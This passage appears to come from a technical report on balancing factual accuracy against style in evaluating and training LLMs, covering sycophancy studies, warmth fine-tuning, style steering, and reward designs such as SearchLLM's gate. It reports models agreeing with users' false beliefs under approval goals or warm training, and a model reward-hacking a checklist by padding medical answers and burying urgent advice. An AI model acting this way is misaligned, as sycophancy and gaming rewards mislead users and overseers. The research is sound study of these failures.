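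A controlled experiment isolates the effect of the goal better by setting it through instructions. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) told six models either to put accuracy first and correct the user's mistakes, or to make the user feel "satisfied, understood, and agreed with" while still giving a reasonable answer. The models answered about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese.

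The researchers combined each instruction with every subset of four kinds of pressure from the user, making 32 versions of the prompt. For example, the user might insult the model's intelligence or tell it to accept the user's description of reality. In a second measurement, the user also suggested a specific wrong answer.

For each model, a regression estimated the average effect of the goal on the log-odds of a correct answer. It coded the truth goal as −1 and the approval goal as +1, so switching from truth to approval changes the log-odds by twice the reported coefficient. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coefficient is −0.577, so the switch multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−1.153), or 0.32. The table applies this conversion to every model and shows how accuracy would change if the model got 90% right under the truth goal.

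| Model | Accuracy if it started at 90% | Odds of accepting the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 85% | × 2.0 (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | × 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67% | × 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | × 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | × 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 15% | × 9.7 |

All six models were less accurate when told to seek approval than when told to seek the truth. However, An and colleagues counted replies without a valid option as wrong, and GPT-5's accuracy fell so much that such replies may explain part of the drop. They also didn't test a neutral instruction, so some of the gap may come from the truth instruction making the models more careful. The approval instruction also asks for agreement, so it changes more than style.

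Some models resist pressure well when nobody tells them to please the user. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. The seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses.

### What happens when a model learns to be warm

Sycophancy earned higher ratings in *PRISM-X*, and people may reward warmth too. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how a warm style affects a model when no raters are involved.

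They took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned five models, or trained them further, on the rewritten replies. On four tests covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'.

The effect was larger when the conversation called for tact. Errors rose by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

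As a check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth, not the extra training, raised error rates in the warm models. Instructing the models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training them to be warm.

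Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three models on three versions of the replies: the originals, one in which every reply was warm, and one in which the tone varied by subject. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points.

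| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between training on long conversations and testing mostly on single questions.

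Their result doesn't refute the cold-style experiment. They used almost ten times as many conversations, and two of their three models have only 8 billion parameters, while the cold-style experiment used larger models such as Llama 70B. Ibrahim and colleagues had already found that their own smallest model lost 8.6 points on a general knowledge test after warmth training. Small models may lose accuracy when trained on almost any narrow set of replies, while larger ones may lose it mainly from learning to be warm.

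A second experiment by Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. This time, making all the replies warm lowered TruthfulQA scores by at most 2 points. But scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. When the tone suited the subject, such as a firm tone for correcting users, MASK scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 points. The experiment had no neutral version, so the firm tone may have helped more than the warmth hurt, and MASK had only 125 questions. Still, both teams' results suggest that constant warmth is riskiest when a user wants the model to say something false.

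Accuracy also depends on the instructions. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the highest score of all the prompts they tried.

### Style and truth inside the model

A model may also become less truthful because it uses some of the same internal components to produce a style and to produce true answers. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for this overlap in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat in their paper on the StyliTruth method, *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*.

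Language models contain many attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the text. Each head outputs a list of numbers, its activation, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers compared activations for answers in ordinary and Shakespearean English and used the average difference as a style direction, s. The average difference between activations for true and false answers gives a truth direction, t.

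A developer can make a model write like Shakespeare by pushing its activations along a style direction, s, a technique called steering. If s is at right angles to the truth direction, t, the push doesn't move the activations along t. If s and t overlap, the push also moves the activations towards truth or away from it. Shen and colleagues found that the overlap was larger in attention heads that were sensitive to both style and truth than in other heads.

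StyliTruth removes the overlap. In the simplest case, with one direction for each property, the corrected truth direction is

t′ = t − [(t · s) / (s · s)] s

This subtracts the part of t that lies along s, so the remainder is perpendicular to s. The full method does the same with several style directions at once. It then pushes the model towards both style and truth, adjusting the strength of each push for every token.

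The researchers tested the method on TruthfulQA in English with a Shakespearean style and in Chinese with the style of the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. The table compares the method with three earlier steering methods. "In style" is the share of answers a classifier recognised as having the target style, and "true" is the share an LLM judge found both truthful and informative.

| Method | Chinese, in style | Chinese, true | English, in style | English, true |
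|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 7.5% | 59.7% | 38.8% | 23.6% |
| ITI | 97.5% | 9.7% | 98.8% | 19.4% |
| DRESS | 98.8% | 30.6% | 97.5% | 33.3% |
| StyliTruth | 91.3% | 50.0% | 97.5% | 38.9% |

The comparison has no unsteered model, so the full effect of steering on truthfulness is unknown. LM-Steer is a rough substitute in Chinese because it hardly changed the style. DRESS scored 29 points below LM-Steer's 59.7%, and StyliTruth scored 10 points below it, so StyliTruth avoided about two thirds of DRESS's loss. In English, even LM-Steer changed the style in more than a third of answers, so it can't serve as a comparable reference.

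Every truth score is a multiple of 1/72, so the test probably had only 72 questions. StyliTruth's lead over DRESS in English would then be four questions, which could easily be chance. Its lead in Chinese would be 14 questions, which is more convincing.

Shen and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which mattered. When they didn't separate the directions, the Chinese truth score fell from 50% to 32%, which supports their explanation. But it fell further, to 20%, when they stopped adjusting the strength for each token, so steering too strongly may damage a model's answers whatever the direction. In one of their examples, a model steered towards Shakespeare's style gave a garbled reply claiming that fowls "can add up numbers as well as man".

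These results probably overstate the risk for ordinary styles. Steering changes the activations directly, while a model that follows an instruction produces the style without that intervention. Imitating Shakespeare is also a much bigger change than using shorter sentences or adding bullets. Training could create a similar overlap, which would fit the warmth results, but nobody in these studies looked for it inside the warm models. A developer can avoid much of the problem by having the model write a plain answer and then restyle it. In *PersonaFactory*, this kept the content the same in 97% of cases.

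### Long answers

If voters favour long answers, training will tend to produce them, and a longer answer has more room for error. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compares the same facts in short and long answers. For each of 600 Wikipedia topics, 16 models answered five factual questions one at a time, then all five in response to a single request. The models had 1 to 12 billion parameters and could not search.

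Almost all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions one at a time. In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. On average, an answer with all five facts would therefore get about two right and three wrong.

Length may not explain the whole drop. A language model wrote the questions from each article, and if it tended to start with the best-known facts, the later questions would have been harder in any order. Asking for the same facts in a random order would separate the two explanations.

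Errors also came in runs. After three wrong facts in a row, the next fact was right only 24% of the time, compared with 57% after four correct facts. Ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum, in which one error leads to another. The simpler explanation is that a model knows some topics better than others, so a run of correct facts is a sign of a familiar topic.

Search should help because the model can look facts up instead of remembering them, but it still has to keep track of more claims and sources in a long answer. However, longer responses were slightly more accurate in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, with errors falling by 0.32 points for every 100 extra characters.

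### Styles that do no harm

Some style changes appear to leave accuracy intact. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) took language models not yet trained to be helpful or safe and showed them a sample question and answer before each real question. GPT-4o restyled the sample answers by making them longer, giving them a more human tone, or dividing them into an introduction, steps and a summary. An LLM judge then scored the models' answers for factuality and other qualities.

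Unchanged samples raised the factuality score by 0.77 points on a five-point scale, and restyled samples raised it by 1.18 to 1.37. In a second set, about refusing harmful requests, samples restyled in the same ways scored about as well as the originals. Long samples gave the biggest gain in both sets, and LLM judges often favour long answers, so the improvement may not be real, but there is no sign that the restyling did harm.

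A clear style can also make errors easier to find. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the original model divided its programs into small named parts, and students could quickly find the part that was wrong. After training, the wrong programs had fewer such parts and more complicated logic. One program from a trained model passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. Rewarding readable code as well might have prevented some of this. Prose can work the same way, since an error is easier to find in two sentences about Pluto than in the sixth paragraph of a 900-word answer.

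*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people were more likely to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong. The researchers suggest that tools for checking answers could restore some scepticism.

### Whether the ratings are to blame

Developers might be able to train on style preferences safely if raters could find the errors. In the example at the start of this section, raising the share of raters who catch the error from 10% to 80% cuts the false answer's share of the votes from 60.5% to 29%, even though raters like polish just as much. The results for models rewarded for true correctness also support this view. Raters with more time and access to the relevant passages would probably have rewarded fewer invented statistics.

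The argument depends on how raters respond once they have found an error. If 55% of those who noticed an error still chose the polished answer containing it, that answer would win even if everyone noticed. Raters might well overlook small errors in this way, such as a date that is wrong by a year. Instructions that put correctness before presentation, like the ones Nvidia's raters received, address this problem, but giving raters more time to check does not.

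Developers also can't easily improve the conditions under which ordinary users give feedback. Someone who clicks thumbs-up usually hasn't checked the reply and may have asked because they didn't know the answer. Developers can give such clicks less weight, or let style affect the reward only after an answer passes a grounding check.

Careful raters also can't repair damage that comes from learning the style. The warm models were trained without any ratings, on replies that were supposed to keep the original facts, and they still became less accurate. To detect this, a developer can train one copy of a model on restyled replies and another on the same replies in a neutral style, then give both the same factual questions. Some of the questions should come from users who are upset or who state a false belief, because the warm models did worst on those.

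## Combining accuracy and style in one evaluation

An evaluator who has measured accuracy and style separately still has to choose between a more accurate system and one that people would rather read. Any rule for that choice sets how much accuracy the evaluator would give up for a style people prefer. This tradeoff is easier to examine if the evaluator writes the rule down before seeing the results.

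### Four rules

The simplest rule is to publish separate scores for accuracy and style. If one system leads on both, nobody has to decide how much each matters. If each system leads on one, readers can apply their own weights, which suits a public leaderboard but doesn't help a product team that has to pick a version. A variant scores style only on accurate answers, so a false answer gets no credit for its formatting. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, takes this approach to safety, averaging helpfulness only over the safe answers. If two systems are accurate on different questions, though, their style averages aren't comparable, and the evaluator should use only the questions that both got right.

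A weighted sum of style and accuracy scores lets a gain in one offset a loss in the other at a fixed rate. With weights of 0.7 on style and 0.3 on accuracy, a gain of 0.1 in style offsets a loss of about 0.23 in accuracy, whether accuracy falls from 1 to 0.77 or from 0.3 to 0.07.

If an evaluation sets a minimum accuracy and ranks the systems that meet it by style, good style can't make up for accuracy below the minimum, but any accuracy above it doesn't affect the ranking. With a minimum of 90%, a system at 91% can beat one at 99% by having nicer headings. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies a similar rule in training. A search model earns extra credit for running several queries and merging the results well, but only if its answer is correct.

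A multiplicative gate multiplies the accuracy and style scores, so a given percentage change in either one changes the combined score by the same percentage. An answer whose accuracy is near zero scores near zero overall, however good its style is. Yuan and colleagues used helpfulness times safety as a training reward, and OpenAI adopted the approach for GPT-5. A true answer with a terrible layout also scores near zero, which an evaluator may not want.

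### What a weighted sum rewards

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions that each came with a checklist. The reward was the weighted share of checklist items that an LLM judge marked as met. On HealthBench, the trained model's score on the checklists for individual questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether the answer got the main decision right.

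The trained model wrote four times as much as before. When told "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long text. The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

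They then kept the wording of every item but gave credit only when an answer met every item in a group of related items. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 34.9. Making the answers 42% shorter brought it only to 27.1, and changing the weights left it at 25.3. The best version of the method, with rewritten groups, reached about 37, still far below the untrained model. The damage also varied by subject. The equivalent score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

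*From Structure to Validity* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It reports that neither new weights nor grouping consistently improved the evaluation when the criteria and the judge's verdicts were held fixed. This is probably because few answers in an ordinary sample exploit a weighted sum, while training favours those that do. A company that uses the same evaluation for every release falls between these two cases, because its developers gradually learn what raises the score.

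A criterion's influence on the total score may also differ from its assigned weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. Its influence is its weight times its gain. Suppose a grounding checker gives supported answers 0.8 on average and unsupported ones 0.6, while a style judge gives good answers 0.9 and poor ones 0.3. The gains are 0.2 for grounding and 0.6 for style. With weights of 0.7 on grounding and 0.3 on style, their influences are 0.14 and 0.18, so style has more influence despite its lower weight.

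Rescaling the scores to equalise the gains made the rankings worse. In one test, Fan and colleagues ranked 75.3% of answer groups entirely correctly without rescaling and 70.3% with it. Stretching the scores for a criterion with a small gain also magnifies their errors. A checker that separates supported from unsupported answers more clearly would avoid the problem.

### How SearchLLM's reward works

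The most detailed example of a gate for search-augmented answers comes from RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social platform. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SearchLLM, the model behind RedNote's AI search. SearchLLM reads the query, the earlier conversation and a pool of posts, web pages and live data, then drafts a plan, selects evidence and writes an answer.

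The reward has two layers, with nine bottom-line criteria and eleven behavioural ones.

| Layer | Group | What the criteria ask |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom line | Grounding | Is the first sentence free of obvious invention? Are the other claims? Does the answer agree with outside knowledge? Does the model decline when it has no evidence? |
| Bottom line | Basic quality | Is the answer coherent, free of contradictions and consistent with earlier turns? |
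| Bottom line | Format | Is the layout well formed and the length acceptable? |
| Behavioural | Relevance | Does the answer address the question, with a sound plan and useful, varied evidence that is on topic and free of conflicts? |
| Behavioural | Richness | Does it make a variety of claims? |
| Behavioural | Concision | Does the main point come first, without digressions or repetition? |

Simple rules check layout and length, and LLM judges score everything else. Each score s is between 0 and 1. The calculation has three steps.

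1. Combine the m bottom-line scores into B, a smoothed geometric mean:

   B = exp[(1/m) × Σ ln((s + δ) / (1 + δ))]

Without δ, this multiplies the scores together and takes the mth root, so a single zero would make B zero. Adding δ, which is 0.01 in SearchLLM, prevents that. It also keeps training stable, because small changes in a score near zero would otherwise cause large relative changes in B.

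2. Combine the behavioural scores into U, an ordinary weighted average with weights chosen by experts.

3. Multiply them: R = B × U.

During training, the model writes 16 responses to each query. Those with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.

The bottom-line and behavioural layers don't correspond to accuracy and style. The bottom-line layer includes length and layout, and the behavioural layer includes conflicts between sources. An evaluator who reuses the formula should first regroup the criteria into accuracy and style, or answers will earn bottom-line points for neat formatting.

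### Calibration with two groups of raters

RedNote's experts scored answers on each criterion and ranked competing answers. Wu and colleagues split the experts into two groups. The blind group saw only the question and the answer, as a user would. The assisted group also saw the evidence citations and the judge's reasoning, which helped them find fluent but false claims. Seeing the reasoning can lead raters to accept the judge's conclusion too readily, so the blind group serves as a check.

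When the groups disagreed, senior experts decided the case and clarified the guidelines. RedNote adopted a new version of a judge only after it did at least as well as the old one on a fixed test set and ran stably alongside the live system.

If a judge's reasoning is wrong about a source, the assisted raters may accept the mistake, and the blind raters lack the evidence to notice it. Both groups then agree, so the case never reaches a senior expert. A third group that sees the sources but not the judge's reasoning would catch some of these errors.

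The calibrated judges matched the experts' verdicts on invented claims 91.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a system that wrote its own criteria for each query and 52.9% for a single trained reward model. On agreement with outside knowledge, the criterion closest to factual accuracy, their lead was only 1.6 points, at 85.8% to 84.2% for both alternatives. In 2,800 comparisons of whole answers, the full system ranked the experts' choice higher about 86% of the time, compared with 71 to 72% for the alternatives.

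### Whether the gate improved the answers

Wu and colleagues compared the gate with a weighted sum of the same criteria, starting from the same model in both cases. The table shows the judges' average scores.

| Criteria | Starting model | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic quality | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Format | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Fit to the query | 0.917 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
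| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Richness | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Concision | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The gate did better than the weighted sum on six of the seven groups. Wu and colleagues argue that the weighted sum allowed behavioural gains at the expense of bottom-line scores, but the results only partly support this explanation. Training with the sum improved all three bottom-line groups over the starting model, and the grounding score ended only 0.012 below the gate's. The gate's largest advantage was in the use of evidence, which is behavioural. The training curves fit the explanation better, since bottom-line scores rose first under the gate and richness rose later.

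The same judges produced both these scores and the training reward, so a model that had learned to exploit their mistakes would also score well. Stronger evidence comes from a blind comparison on 1,000 queries, in which human experts also preferred the gated model to the alternatives they saw.

RedNote then tested the model on live users, with 10% of traffic for each version. Valid consumption, the share of sessions in which someone spent more than five seconds on the answer, rose by 1.03%. Repeat searches, in which someone rephrased the query right after seeing the answer, fell by 2.81%. Both changes were statistically significant. RedNote compared the model with the starting model rather than the one trained on a weighted sum, so the results show the benefit of the training as a whole, not of the gate alone.

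Neither measure shows that the answers became more accurate. Five seconds is enough to read about 20 words, but hardly enough to open a source. One of RedNote's examples is about a succulent with lumps on its leaves. Both models diagnosed anthracnose, but the starting model called it a bacterial disease and recommended an antibiotic, while SearchLLM correctly called it fungal and recommended a fungicide. The owner would probably read either answer for more than five seconds, then buy the treatment without searching again.

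Fewer repeat searches can even be a bad sign. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges seemed to prompt people to check answers, so a system that dropped its hedges might reduce repeat searches by making people too confident.

RedNote also audits a daily sample of answers for severe errors. Wu and colleagues say the rate stayed minimal but give no figure. Because these errors are so rare, an audit needs many answers to detect an improvement. To distinguish a severe error rate of 1% from 0.5%, auditors would have to check about 4,700 answers from each version.

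### How more criteria weaken the gate

An example shows how the gate affects a polished answer with poor grounding. The polished answer has bottom-line scores of 1 for basic quality and 0.1 for grounding, and U = 0.9. A plain answer scores 1 on both and has U = 0.6. The weighted sum uses the average of the bottom-line scores, with a weight of 0.7 on style.

Polished: 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.795

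Plain: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

The polished answer wins before the gate is applied. With the gate at δ = 0.05, the score of 0.1 becomes 0.15 / 1.05 = 0.143, and the score of 1 stays at 1.

Polished: √(1 × 0.143) × 0.9 = 0.34

Plain: 1 × 0.6 = 0.60

The plain answer wins easily. But the result changes if the evaluator adds eight more bottom-line criteria, such as valid layout and no gibberish, and both answers pass them all. The polished answer's B rises to the tenth root of 0.143, or 0.82, and its reward is 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.74. It wins again, although its grounding is no better than before.

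This happens because the geometric mean takes a root, which spreads one failure over all the criteria. In this example, the polished answer wins once there are five criteria. SearchLLM has nine, and with its smaller δ of 0.01 the polished answer would still win, by 0.70 to 0.60. If the polished answer's grounding score were 0 instead of 0.1, it would lose by 0.54 to 0.60. The gate therefore depends heavily on whether a judge gives a bad answer zero or slightly more.

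The weighted sum has the same weakness. The plain answer wins with two criteria if the weight on style is below 0.6, but with ten criteria it wins only if that weight is below about 0.23.

Multiplying all the scores without taking a root would solve this problem, but small doubts from many judges would then lower a good answer's score too much. An answer that scored 0.95 on each of ten criteria would get a B of only 0.60. It is safer to take grounding out of the mean and multiply by it separately. The polished answer would then get 0.143 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.13, however many other criteria there were.

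### A hard minimum and a checker that errs

The strictest remedy is to give an answer no credit if its grounding falls below a minimum. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme form of this in training, giving a model a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between its answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. With Qwen3-4B, this reward reduced the rate of false claims in long answers by 43.0%, compared with 29.1% for a reward that gave partial credit for supported claims. It also harmed general quality less, with scores on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, falling by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for partial credit.

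The accuracy minimum should be based on the number of serious false claims, because a model can raise the share of supported claims by adding irrelevant facts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that a reward based on counts of supported claims rises when the model adds true statements that don't answer the question. About two fifths of long answers contained such filler. If an answer has eight supported claims and two false ones, 80% of its claims are supported. Adding ten true but irrelevant facts raises this to 90% without correcting either error.

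A hard minimum also rejects a good answer outright whenever the checker wrongly marks it as bad. Suppose a checker correctly classifies 92% of good answers and 92% of bad ones, which is roughly how often SearchLLM's judges agreed with experts overall on invented claims. If 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, the checker blocks 92 of them but also blocks 72 of the 900 good ones, so about 44% of the answers it blocks are good.

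The loss is much worse if the rule requires every claim to pass. Answers in Google's AI Overviews average 13 claims. If the checker wrongly rejects 8% of good claims, and its errors are independent, only 34% of flawless answers of that length pass (0.92¹³). Even if it wrongly rejects only 1%, about one in eight fails.

These errors may also favour one system. A checker that can't read paywalled papers will reject answers that cite them, so a system that cites free blogs can win with worse sources.

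One way to lose fewer good answers is to have a person review the rejected ones. In the example with 1,000 answers, the person would review 164 and recover up to 72 good ones. Another way is to tolerate a single doubtful verdict. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to train models on questions about images. An answer gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two, but it is allowed to partly meet one.

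### A plan for an imagined product

Imagine a search assistant that people use for facts, restaurant tips and medical advice. Its developers have a new version, B, with a friendlier tone and better layout than the current version, A, and want to know whether to replace A with B.

1. Write the release rule first. For each type of question, decide what counts as a serious error and how common such errors may be. Version B passes if its serious error rate is below the maximum with 95% confidence, no expert has an unresolved objection, and people prefer its style.

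2. Draw 500 recent questions of each type from the product's logs. Keep a separate fixed set for comparing releases over time, and include questions from users who are upset or state a false belief. Put every question to both versions on the same day, through the public product, and save the cited pages.

3. Check the claims for grounding and truth, using lists of required content and likely errors that experts wrote in advance, and at least 400 hand-labelled claims to correct the automatic checker's results. For medical questions, doctors should read all 1,000 answers, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes each.

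4. Collect votes on style with content-matched pairs that show correct answers in A's style and in B's. About 980 votes for each type of question, at a cost of roughly £390 in pay, are enough to detect a 55% preference if a fifth are ties.

5. Plant errors. Test the raters with about 100 altered pairs, and give the automatic checker 200 sound answers and 200 with an altered fact or a swapped link, to measure its false alarms and misses separately.

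6. Report each type of question on its own line, with the number of answers behind each rate.

Here is a possible result.

| Question type | Serious errors, A | Serious errors, B | Upper limit for B | Maximum | Prefer B's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 10 of 500 | 11 of 500 | 3.6% | 5% | 61% |
| Restaurants | 30 of 500 | 35 of 500 | 9% | 10% | 64% |
| Medical | 1 of 500 | 4 of 500 | 1.8% | 1% | 66% |

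The developers should release B for facts and restaurants and keep A for medical questions. B's observed medical error rate is 0.8%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.8%. With 500 answers, a version can meet the 1% maximum only if the doctors find at most one serious error. The difference between one error and four could be chance, so the developers can check more answers before rejecting B. If they had combined all the questions into one score, the popular style and the many harmless restaurant tips would have hidden the problem.

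An expert's objection should count in a release decision even when no metric supports it. After its sycophantic update, OpenAI made a commitment that covers problems that show up only in proxy measures or qualitative signals. Each objection needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it, because otherwise objections will either block every release or never block any.

### How the stakes change the rule

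The developers can estimate how many extra errors a better style can justify. If the better style adds a benefit g per answer and a serious error does harm L, the change is a net benefit only if the error rate rises by less than g / L. If a bad restaurant tip does 50 times as much harm as the better style does good, the limit is two percentage points, and B's increase from 6% to 7% is within it.

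For medical advice, L might be 10,000 times g, so the acceptable increase in the error rate would be 0.01 percentage points. With an error rate of around 0.5%, the developers would have to check nearly 8 million answers from each version to detect such a change. Since they can't tell whether the trade is worthwhile, they shouldn't make it. Style should decide only between versions that both meet the medical minimum and show no sign of differing in accuracy.

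For medical questions, the minimum should cover dangerous omissions as well as false claims, because an answer about a baby's fever can be true in every sentence and still omit when to call a doctor. In one reply quoted in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The developers should treat such late placement as a serious error in medical answers, even though order is mostly a matter of style in an answer about Pluto.

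A strict medical rule can also hurt someone by withholding a correct answer. When an answer fails the check, the product should still show any urgent advice and link to an official health page.

The developers can rely more on users to report errors in restaurant answers, because someone who finds the door locked knows the answer was wrong and can report it the same evening. A patient who took the wrong dose may never connect the harm to the answer, so doctors should keep auditing a random sample of medical answers after the release. If serious errors exceed the maximum, the developers should restore the old version.
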